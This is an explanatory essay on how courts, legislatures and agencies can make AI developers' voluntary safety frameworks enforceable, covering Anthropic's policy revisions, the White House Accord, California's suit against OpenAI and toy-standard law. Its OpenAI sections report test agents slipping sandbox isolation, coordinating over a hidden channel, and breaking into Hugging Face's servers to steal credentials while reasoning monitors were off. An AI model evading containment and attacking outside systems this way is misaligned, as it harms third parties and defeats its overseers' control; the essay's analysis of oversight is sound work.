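# How public supervision can make companies' own AI safety rules enforceable

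## Private AI safety rules and the powers that make supervision public

A safety framework is a document that sets out how an AI developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as a model helping someone build biological weapons or carrying out sabotage itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted one in September 2023. Wildeford, reporting from a summit in Paris in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, wrote that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati firm G42 all had one by early 2025.

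Each of these companies wrote its own safety framework. By default, the company also interprets the framework, judges its own compliance, and changes the rules when it likes. Lawmakers have still used these frameworks as a foundation for laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

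Public supervision starts when a court, legislature or agency reviews a private rule, or a company's compliance with it, and has legal power to act on what it finds. The legal power matters most, because an agency that only receives a copy of a safety framework cannot require the company to revise it.

### What a safety framework contains

A typical framework covers the kinds of harm the developer worries about, the level of capability at which each becomes serious, the safeguards required at that level, and who decides. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, covers all four.

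It has four capability thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower of these if it could significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make such weapons. It crosses the higher one if it could help expert-backed teams make new weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The third threshold covers models with so much access and autonomy that they could plausibly carry out sabotage, for instance by tampering with the training of their successors. The fourth, for automated research, covers models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

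Anthropic lists two sets of safeguards for each threshold, one that it plans to adopt itself and one that it thinks the whole industry should adopt. These sometimes differ widely. For automated research, Anthropic thinks the industry should provide a strong argument that not even teams backed by top-tier states could use or steal a model to cause catastrophe. For its own part, it promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and published reports on the results. It adds that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced.

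Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a model goes ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has an oversight role at the company, are normally told afterwards. The company needs their approval in advance only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the judgement calls on what the policy means.

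None of this binds Anthropic as a statute or contract would. A policy of this kind is a company's statement about its own future conduct, and nobody outside can compel the company to keep it unless some other law applies. SB 53 obliges large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the suit against OpenAI in California relies on general law. Wildeford also points to negligence law, under which a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care will often look at what similar companies do, so a voluntary practice can become the standard in a lawsuit. In each case, a legislature or court gives the policy its legal effect. Where legal requirements differ from its policy, Anthropic says it will address them in separate documents.

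### How Anthropic changed its own pledge

According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in its original policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 dropped that promise in its general form. Anthropic argues that it faces a collective action problem, because if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may be no safer. So it moved its most demanding standards into the industry column and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." An appendix keeps the promise under two conditions, and Anthropic judges whether each is met. It will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor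 will soon have one, but only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs.

People still disagree about how much changed. *responsible scaling policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post also concedes that readers could easily think the company was binding itself. In the discussion of the post on LessWrong, a related forum, a commenter replied that the old text plainly read as unconditional, and that if the promise had always depended on other companies, Anthropic could have written that down. Both may well be right. A promise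 can read as unconditional while its author keeps the power to amend it, and that combination makes such documents hard to rely on.

Anthropic can amend its policy without the agreement of any outside body. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it in consultation with the trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect. The changelog in the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions after 3.0, the last dated 8 July. These versions did not all move the policy in the same direction. According to Anthropic's page of updates (2026), the 29 April version gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, while the May version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

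More than one company does this. Wildeford notes that in early 2025 Google removed a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, which it had made in 2018 after its staff protested.

A company with no binding rule can still hold back. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it stays free to pause whenever it sees fit. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company describes these steps as voluntary, so it can also end them when it chooses, and nobody outside the company has a say in whether the reasons for the pause have gone away.

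### The White House Accord: a promise with no public reviewer

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The text is about a page long. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers of controls and audits, under which each company is to have:

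1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended";
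4. an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and sees to it that the company acts on them.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the Accord creates no penalties, no certification process and no role for a federal agency in checking compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it has no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company picks its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board.

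*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, counts companies' freedom to choose their auditors as a strength because it avoids the problems of government licensing. It also suggests that the Accord can be enforced, because the companies made their promises in public and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could punish them for breaking those promises. The FTC would do this through a deception claim, a legal action arguing that a company's public statements about its own practices were misleading. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor would be exposed to such a claim, but one that hired an undemanding auditor and described the arrangement truthfully probably would not. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors, though her own firm sells AI assurance services.

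Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* two months after signing the Accord. He writes that Anthropic, which he heads, has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access similar to an employee's. He had committed the company to this before the signing, so little of the credit belongs to the Accord. The essay also proposes legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and the overall pace of development. Scripps News notes that his proposals go further than the Accord, with mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties and rules for models that companies use only internally. The Accord says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

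### Six powers a reviewer can hold

BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) distinguishes review from accountability. In a review, government and industry exchange information. Accountability also requires standards, transparency, independent evaluation, and some way to test conduct against public expectations and stated commitments. BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation schemes for industry, thinks independent private bodies can supply much of this. Public bodies require finer distinctions, because "oversight" may refer to any of six legal powers. The table shows who usually holds each power in the United States.

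| Power | What the reviewer can do | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Receive notice | Learn that a rule exists or has changed | Agencies, where a statute requires companies to file |
| Demand information | Compel documents or testimony | Legislative committees by subpoena; agencies by investigative order; courts once a lawsuit is under way |
| Object by a deadline | Stop a rule by acting in time | Agencies |
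| Approve or reject | Keep a rule from taking effect without consent | Agencies; courts, for some settlements |
| Modify or write the rule | Replace the company's text with a public one | Legislatures by statute; agencies, where a statute lets them |
| Punish a breach | Impose fines, damages or orders | Courts; agencies, where a statute lets them |

An agency can hold all six powers, but only if a legislature grants them, and legislatures often grant only one or two. A legislature can question a company and can write the rule itself by passing a law. It rarely judges a single company's policy, and the US Constitution forbids it to punish a named party by statute. Once somebody brings a case, a court can order a company to pay or to change its conduct. Courts seldom draft safety rules, though, and a judge reviewing a settlement can generally accept or reject it but not rewrite its terms.

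Some combinations of supervisory powers have names. Under notification-only review, a company must tell a public body about its rule but does not need approval. Where silence counts as approval, the rule takes effect unless the body objects by a deadline, so a busy or understaffed agency approves many rules without reading them. Under narrow review, the body may reject a rule on only one ground, such as conflict with a statute, and cannot judge the rule's quality.

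An agency can hold one of the six powers without holding those listed before it. For example, a statute can entitle an agency to notice of a company's rule and let it fine the company for breaking that rule, but grant none of the powers in between. Such an agency can enforce the rule strictly but has no say over what it contains.

### Whether the company followed the rule, and whether the rule is good enough

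A compliance audit independently checks whether a developer has done what its framework says. An adequacy review judges whether the framework itself is good enough. A company that follows a weak rule can pass the audit and fail the review. It is also possible to break a strict rule without making anyone less safe.

Anthropic provides an example of the latter, at least by its own account. In October 2024 it published a list of ways it had not fully met the letter of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy specified. The company judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests to six months because, it said, rushing made the tests worse.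 That may be correct, but the company itself found the breach, assessed its seriousness and relaxed the rule, and outsiders have only its word on how serious the breach was.

The more recent arrangements bring in outsiders, mostly to check whether companies follow their own rules. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to review whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. Anthropic specifies that this review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." The Accord's external auditor similarly checks whether controls operate "as intended" by the company. The four layers include no test of whether the intended controls are adequate.

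Anthropic provides something closer to an adequacy review. It publishes regular Risk Reports on its models, and outside experts may comment publicly on the strength of the reasoning in them. Version 3.0 requires this outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The experts normally receive the report after executives have approved it, and they can disagree publicly but cannot stop a release. Anthropic seems to accept that this is a stopgap. It writes that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which of their safety arguments are adequate.

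Checking compliance is easiest to separate from judging adequacy when a rule is specific. Anyone with the records can check whether a company ran a test within three months. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy moves away from fixed lists of controls, which the company found too rigid, and towards requiring a "strong argument" that risk is low. An auditor can't decide whether a company made a strong argument without judging how strong it is, so the compliance audit becomes an adequacy review. A court would face the same difficulty.

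Specific rules also have a drawback when a public body can punish a company for breaking its rules but cannot judge whether those rules are adequate. Each precise promise then adds much more to the company's legal exposure than a vague or modest one would, so the company has a reason to keep its promises vague or modest.

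## California and OpenAI: enforcing safety promises under general law

A public official can sometimes enforce a company's safety promises without a statute written for AI. California has tried this twice with OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. In October 2025 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used charity law to obtain conditions on how OpenAI governs safety. In November 2026 he sued the company under consumer protection and nuisance law after its AI agents broke into another company's servers.

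### The 2025 restructuring: conditions under charity law

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in every area, benefits all of humanity. In 2024 its plan to become a for-profit company became public. A charity can't simply hand its assets to investors, and state attorneys general enforce that rule. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

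The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, pressed OpenAI, which then proposed to leave the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. In late October 2025, both attorneys general agreed, with conditions, not to object. Bonta's conditions are in a signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

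The safety conditions centre on the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI also agreed to write a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions, and to send Bonta a copy. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, though he can attend its meetings. When the company's directors decide a safety question, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

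The committee can veto a release, but the attorneys general have much weaker powers. The nonprofit must give Bonta's office advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, with no minimum notice period. It must give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of its own right to appoint the company's directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Bonta can hire experts to review those transactions at the nonprofit's expense, and senior people from the company must be available to meet his office every quarter. Jennings gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. The California agreement doesn't specifically require OpenAI to tell the state when it rewrites its safety framework, or when the committee blocks a model or allows its release.

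The agreement is still firmer than a safety framework. OpenAI cannot end it without the state's written consent, and the San Francisco Superior Court hears any dispute. But in one paragraph, OpenAI promises that the committee "will continue to have" its power to halt releases, then promises to give notice of material changes to the committee's authority. If OpenAI gave notice that it was removing the power, a judge would have to decide which sentence governs.

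When the deal was new, Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under it. There is some evidence that it has had one. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of the restructuring, cites testimony that Kolter gave in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that it had met no pushback. As far as the public record shows, he did not explain what worried the committee.

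The group also sees weaknesses. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that they have their own staff. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board, although the agreement required a second by late October. These concerns are reasonable, but the point about staff relies on a lack of published information from OpenAI, so it is weaker evidence than Kolter's sworn account.

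A power to halt releases could not have prevented the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, because the attack happened while OpenAI was testing models. The committee's wider right of approval might have covered the tests. But Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never said publicly what it thinks "safety and security" includes, and nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about the warning signs.

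### The Hugging Face attack as evidence

OpenAI was testing how well its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It ran them in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Not For Private Gain outlines what happened next. Some 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a channel and used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, ran code on its servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI realised its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

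A court may give more weight to the weeks before the attack than to the attack itself. According to the same chronology, the agents had been using an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the attack followed within days. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its automated monitors of the models' written reasoning did not run on these tests.

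Bonta needs facts like these to show that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, and many of them come from OpenAI's own publications. Publishing them is to the company's credit, but a developer that investigates itself thoroughly and publishes the results also gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it.

### People v. OpenAI: the two claims

Bonta filed the case on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court, against both the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company, OpenAI Group PBC. It was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The claims below are allegations. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes.

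The first claim uses California's Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff needs to prove only one of the three. A practice is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public. It is unlawful if it breaks another law, which the plaintiff can enforce through section 17200.

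In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about how it tested its experimental models. He alleges that the company promised strict control, constant oversight, secure sandboxes and robust monitoring, but deliberately removed protections from the models during testing and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, including Australian government websites in June.

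Bonta further alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Such a breach helps the state indirectly, as evidence. If OpenAI's rules required a safeguard and its staff skipped it, then a public assurance that the safeguard was in place was false, and people at the company were in a position to know it. The rule may also be evidence of what OpenAI considered reasonable care. The breach alone isn't enough, because no general law obliges a company to follow its internal rules, and a company doesn't deceive the public merely by breaking a policy the public has never seen.

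Whether the state also relies on SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, matters because a breach of that statute could count as an unlawful practice under section 17200. The complaint's heading cites only section 17200 and the nuisance statute, but a plaintiff can name the other laws in the body. IBTimes UK's account of the first claim mentions misleading statements and unauthorised access but not SB 53.

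The second claim is public nuisance, under section 3494 of the Civil Code. A public nuisance is a serious and unreasonable interference that affects a community or a considerable number of people, such as pollution of a town's air by a factory. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

This claim does not depend on anything OpenAI promised, since a company that had published nothing about safety could still create a nuisance. The court would have to judge whether OpenAI's testing was reasonable, which is much closer to an adequacy review than to a compliance audit. Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends beyond land and pollution. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's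 highest court threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioids. California's courts are therefore relatively favorable to Bonta's theory, but he is asking them to apply it to something new.

### The 80 incidents, the remedies and OpenAI's reply

Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. But IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure's significance depends on what counts as losing control, and some of the incidents may have been minor. The state says it cannot tell how serious they were because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen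 messages.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to test and develop its models safely. He also wants OpenAI to return money or property it gained through unfair competition (restitution) and to give up the profits from any misconduct (disgorgement). He seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

The size of those penalties would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents once for each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a tiny sum for OpenAI, in which the nonprofit's stake alone is worth close to $200 billion. But a court can also count misleading communications, and there may be a great many of those. Johnson & Johnson came to owe California about $302 million that way over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Whatever the penalties, the order to test safely would probably matter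 more to OpenAI. A judge can punish a company for defying an order only if the order is clear about what the company must do, so this one will have to specify what safe testing means. The two sides' lawyers and experts will most likely draft that definition.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has found. He told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. He added that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

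Pusateri has a point about the other companies, since NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have both found that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. This might help OpenAI against the nuisance claim, where a court could ask whether its testing was unreasonable by industry standards. It's little help against the deception claim, which depends on whether OpenAI did what it said it did.

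### How a deception claim turns a promise into a duty

Deception law forbids companies to mislead people, but it doesn't oblige them to promise anything. A company that makes a claim about itself must make the claim true or stop making it. The FTC has built much of American privacy protection by enforcing this rule, and in its case against Facebook, a voluntary promise ended in a fine of billions of dollars.

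Facebook told users they could control who saw their information, though no general federal privacy law required it to offer that control. In 2011 the FTC announced a complaint alleging that the site did not work as Facebook had told users. Users could restrict their information to friends, but apps that those friends used could collect it anyway. In December 2009 Facebook had changed the site in a way that made public some information users had marked as private, such as their lists of friends. Facebook also said it had verified the security of certain apps, but the FTC alleged that it had not. This last allegation is similar to the one against OpenAI, since in both cases a company described a safety check that it allegedly did not carry out.

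At trial, the FTC would have had to show that Facebook's statements were likely to mislead people acting reasonably and were material, meaning likely to affect people's choices. It would not have had to show that Facebook intended to deceive anyone or that any user lost money. Facebook settled instead. The final order, issued in 2012, barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to set up a privacy programme, with checks by an independent assessor every two years for twenty years.

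Facebook paid no fine in 2012, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. But under the FTC's order, Facebook now owed the government a duty that the company could not change on its own. After the FTC concluded that Facebook had broken the order, the company agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion.

Section 17200 works in a similar way, except that California can seek penalties for the first violation. The state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but it doesn't have to show that anyone believed them. If the state wins, the court could order OpenAI not to misdescribe its testing, and any later misdescription would violate that order.

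OpenAI could comply with that order either by monitoring every test or by no longer claiming to. To make the company monitor its tests, the state needs a settlement that requires it, as Facebook's settlement required a privacy programme, or a ruling that unmonitored testing is itself unfair or a nuisance.

### What deception claims cannot reach

A company can usually escape a promise by openly withdrawing it before acting. Privacy law partly limits this, because the company still holds data it collected under the old promise. The FTC treated Facebook's 2009 change as unlawful partly because Facebook applied it to information users had already provided. A safety promise about future models has no equivalent to that earlier data. When Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause, it published the new text, which applies to models it trains afterwards. Someone might argue that customers or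 employees had committed themselves to the company because of the old pledge, but that case would be much harder to make.

Vague promises are also hard to enforce. Courts tend to treat general boasts as opinion, and a statement has to be definite enough that evidence could prove it false. The statements Bonta attributes to OpenAI vary in how definite they are. "Constant oversight" is a factual claim, which a log showing that nobody was watching would disprove. "Robust" monitoring is closer to opinion, and OpenAI could argue that its monitoring was robust by the standards of the time.

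The state must also show that the statements mattered to the people who heard them. This was easy in the Facebook case because the people who read the promise were the people whose information leaked. It is harder to show for OpenAI's promises about testing, because its customers mostly choose a chatbot that is useful or cheap, and the victims of the attack were outsiders who may never have read OpenAI's statements. Bonta can reply that businesses care whether their AI supplier can control its own systems, particularly after agents obtained administrator-level access to parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. That seems plausible to me, but he will need evidence.

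Timing is another weakness. The agents were using their message board in May, the attack came in July and the state sued in November. A court can stop a danger before anyone gets hurt, but a prosecutor first has to know about it, and most of what Bonta knows comes from OpenAI. Reuters reports that AI companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. Other states also need information from OpenAI. A coalition of attorneys general wrote to demand it and asserted that the company may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The lawsuit could help Bonta learn more, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand over documents it withheld in response to his subpoenas.

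The most worrying limit is that companies may respond by promising less. OpenAI's main safety framework is its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025. In May 2026 it also published the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and with European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the first. By the group's account, the newer framework omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of capability. The older framework provides for outside evaluations, while the newer one states only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The newer one also largely leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is where the Hugging Face attack began.

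This fits the theory that legal exposure makes companies cautious about what they promise, though it doesn't prove it. OpenAI may simply have written what the new laws required. It also kept the Preparedness Framework in force, and here general law has an advantage over SB 53, because a deception claim can rest on any public statement, including a blog post, an interview or a framework that the company never filed under a statute. OpenAI can therefore limit its exposure under SB 53 by writing a modest framework for it, but to limit its exposure to deception claims it would have to promise less in all its public statements, and customers, employees and journalists would notice.

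### Florida's request for a court-made reviewer

Florida has asked a court for more than California has. Its attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman over ChatGPT on 1 June 2026 in Highlands County. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance among the grounds, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The attorney general also wants to hold Altman personally liable. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT's users.

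In September Florida filed a motion to bar OpenAI from developing new models unless a third party approves first. By contrast, the 2025 agreement gave a veto to a committee of OpenAI's own nonprofit, and the White House Accord lets each company choose an auditor who cannot block anything.

Courts have appointed outside experts before. The 2002 judgment that settled the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft set up a committee of three technical experts to work inside the company and check its compliance. But those experts could not stop Microsoft from developing a product, and they had a detailed judgment to check the company's conduct against. A reviewer of new AI models would need a standard for deciding which ones are safe enough to build. The consumer protection law that Florida relies on does not contain one, so the judge would have to write it or leave it to the reviewer.

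The request also goes well beyond the harm at issue. Judges normally fit an injunction to the wrong the plaintiff has proved, but Florida filed its motion three months after suing, before any trial. Even if the state proves that ChatGPT endangered its users, that would more naturally support an order about ChatGPT than a ban on training new models. And an order against OpenAI would bind only OpenAI, so its competitors could keep developing models without anyone's approval.

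## Toy safety and AI inquiries: what legislatures can do with private rules

Florida's motion would leave a judge or an outside reviewer to create a standard for safe AI. A legislature has the easier option of turning a private body's existing rule into law. Congress did this for toys in 2008, in a statute that also sets out what happens when the private body revises the rule.

Legislators who lack the time or votes to pass a statute can still hold an inquiry, as committees in Australia and the United States did in autumn 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems.

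### How a private toy standard became law

ASTM International is a private organisation whose committees of manufacturers, consumer advocates and other experts write technical standards. One standard, F963, covers toy hazards such as magnets, cords and toxic substances. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025), which argues for governing AI through private standards, points out that companies normally adopt them because the market rewards it, not because a state requires it. In 2007, a wave of recalls, many involving toys with lead paint, persuaded Congress that voluntary standards were not enough for toys.

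The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 made F963 binding. Under the U.S. Code's *Mandatory toy safety standards*, the 2007 edition "as it exists on August 14, 2008" counts as a standard issued by the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency responsible for household products. Congress left out the section on flammability and any provisions that repeated existing federal rules.

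The Act also requires ASTM to notify the Commission of any proposed revision to the standard. The Commission then has 90 days to object, and can do so only on the ground that the revision "does not improve the safety" of the product. If it objects, the old text stays in force. Otherwise, the revision becomes law 180 days after the notice.

In this narrow review, the Commission compares the new edition with the old one and doesn't have to decide whether either is good enough. A revision that fixed a small part of a serious problem would therefore pass. The Commission could reject a revision that made toys cheaper to test but no safer, but if it doesn't object in time, the revision counts as approved.

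Congress has used the same approach for other products. For infant products, the U.S. Code sets the same periods of 90 and 180 days, though the Commission can choose a later starting date. An older provision covers a private standard meant to stop automatic garage doors from trapping people, and gives the Commission 30 days to object to a revision.

The Commission can also set stricter requirements than ASTM's, though writing a rule takes an agency much longer than objecting to one. The toy statute required it to assess F963 with consumer groups and independent engineers, and to issue stricter rules wherever these would further reduce injuries. It must keep reviewing those rules so that they provide the highest feasible level of safety.

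### How often the Commission objects

The toy standard's history suggests that the Commission seldom objects. After Congress acted, ASTM issued its first two revisions in 2008 and 2011. According to CPSC's *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys*, the binding standard then consisted of the 2011 edition plus the 2007 edition's section on toy chests. ASTM's 2016, 2017 and 2023 editions later became mandatory.

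The Commission seems to have partly rejected the revision by keeping the old toy-chest section. Under the statute, old text stays in force beside a revision only if the Commission has found that the change did not improve safety. A toy chest's heavy lid can fall on a child's neck, and a child who climbs inside can suffocate. The old section addressed both dangers, and it would have been hard to argue that toys were safer without it.

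The Commission rarely objects, which may mean that ASTM writes good revisions, or that an agency with many products to watch lets most revisions through. Commission staff also take part in ASTM's committees, so they can raise a problem long before the 90-day review begins. An AI regulator would benefit much less from a deadline if it first saw a new safety framework on the day the company filed it.

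### Adopting today's text or tomorrow's

When Congress adopted the 2007 edition of F963, its members could read what they were voting for. If ASTM had rewritten the standard the next day, the law would have stayed the same. The drawback is that toymakers would still have to follow the 2007 edition after everyone, including ASTM, agreed that it was out of date, and Congress would have to pass a new law for every update.

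A statute can instead adopt a standard along with any later amendments by the private body that wrote it. That keeps the law current, but it also gives the private body the power to make law, because each new edition binds people without a vote by their elected representatives. Kansas once required electrical wiring to follow the privately written National Electrical Code, and in 1919 the state's highest court struck the law down. The court said the legislature should copy any rule it wanted from the code into a bill and pass it. Federal courts apply a similar principle, the private nondelegation doctrine, under which private bodies may help make binding rules only if a public agency keeps the final authority.

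The toy statute is a compromise in which revisions to F963 become law automatically unless a public agency stops them. Whether the agency uses that power matters a lot, because a private committee's revision can displace a rule that a state legislature passed. Federal toy standards generally override different state rules on the same hazard, unless the state rule is old enough to qualify for protection or the Commission grants an exemption.

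Mueller and Yoo list speed as an advantage of private standards, and they concede that industry can capture the bodies that write them. Both points apply more strongly to AI safety frameworks. ASTM's committees at least include people who don't make toys, whereas an AI developer writes its framework alone and for itself. The frameworks also change faster. Anthropic revised its February 2026 policy several times by early July, so a statute that incorporated the February text would have been out of date by summer.

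Suppose Congress had applied the toy procedure to Anthropic's policy. An agency could have rejected the February version on the ground that dropping the general pledge to pause did not improve safety, and the old pledge would have remained binding. Anthropic would have replied that a pause by one careful company may not make the world any safer. The agency would have had 90 days to decide who was right. When it reviews toy standards, an agency can consult injury records and laboratory tests, but nobody has comparable data on whether one AI safety framework prevents more harm than another.

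### Why Congress cannot keep a veto for itself

Congress cannot do the checking itself through a statute that makes private revisions law unless the House or the Senate votes against them. The Supreme Court ruled this out in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

Jagdish Chadha came to the United States as a student and stayed after his visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, but the statute let either house of Congress overrule such decisions, and in 1975 the House passed a resolution to deport him. The Supreme Court held the resolution unconstitutional. Because the resolution changed a person's legal rights, it was an act of lawmaking, and the Constitution requires laws to pass both houses and go to the president for signature or veto.

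Justice Byron White dissented. He argued that modern government depends on Congress handing broad powers to agencies, and that the legislative veto let Congress do so while keeping control. Without the veto, he said, Congress would have to write impossibly detailed statutes or trust the agencies. His practical point has held up fairly well. In 1981 Congress had given itself a veto over the Consumer Product Safety Commission's own rules, by a resolution of both houses that did not go to the president. After *Chadha*, Congress could no longer use it.

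Congress can still cancel an agency's rule by passing a law, and since 1996 it has had a faster procedure for doing so. But the president must sign the law, or two-thirds of each house must override a veto. Congress therefore can't easily stop a rule the president supports, and an agency run by the president's appointees is unlikely to issue rules the president opposes.

Australia's parliament has the power that Congress lost. Ministers and agencies must present most of their regulations to parliament, and either house can disallow all or part of one without the agreement of the other house or the government. A member has 15 sitting days to propose this. If the house does not deal with the motion within another 15 sitting days, the regulation lapses. Inaction therefore ends the regulation, whereas under the American toy statute it lets a rule take effect. Australian regulations also can't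 adopt future editions of an outside document unless an act of parliament allows it.

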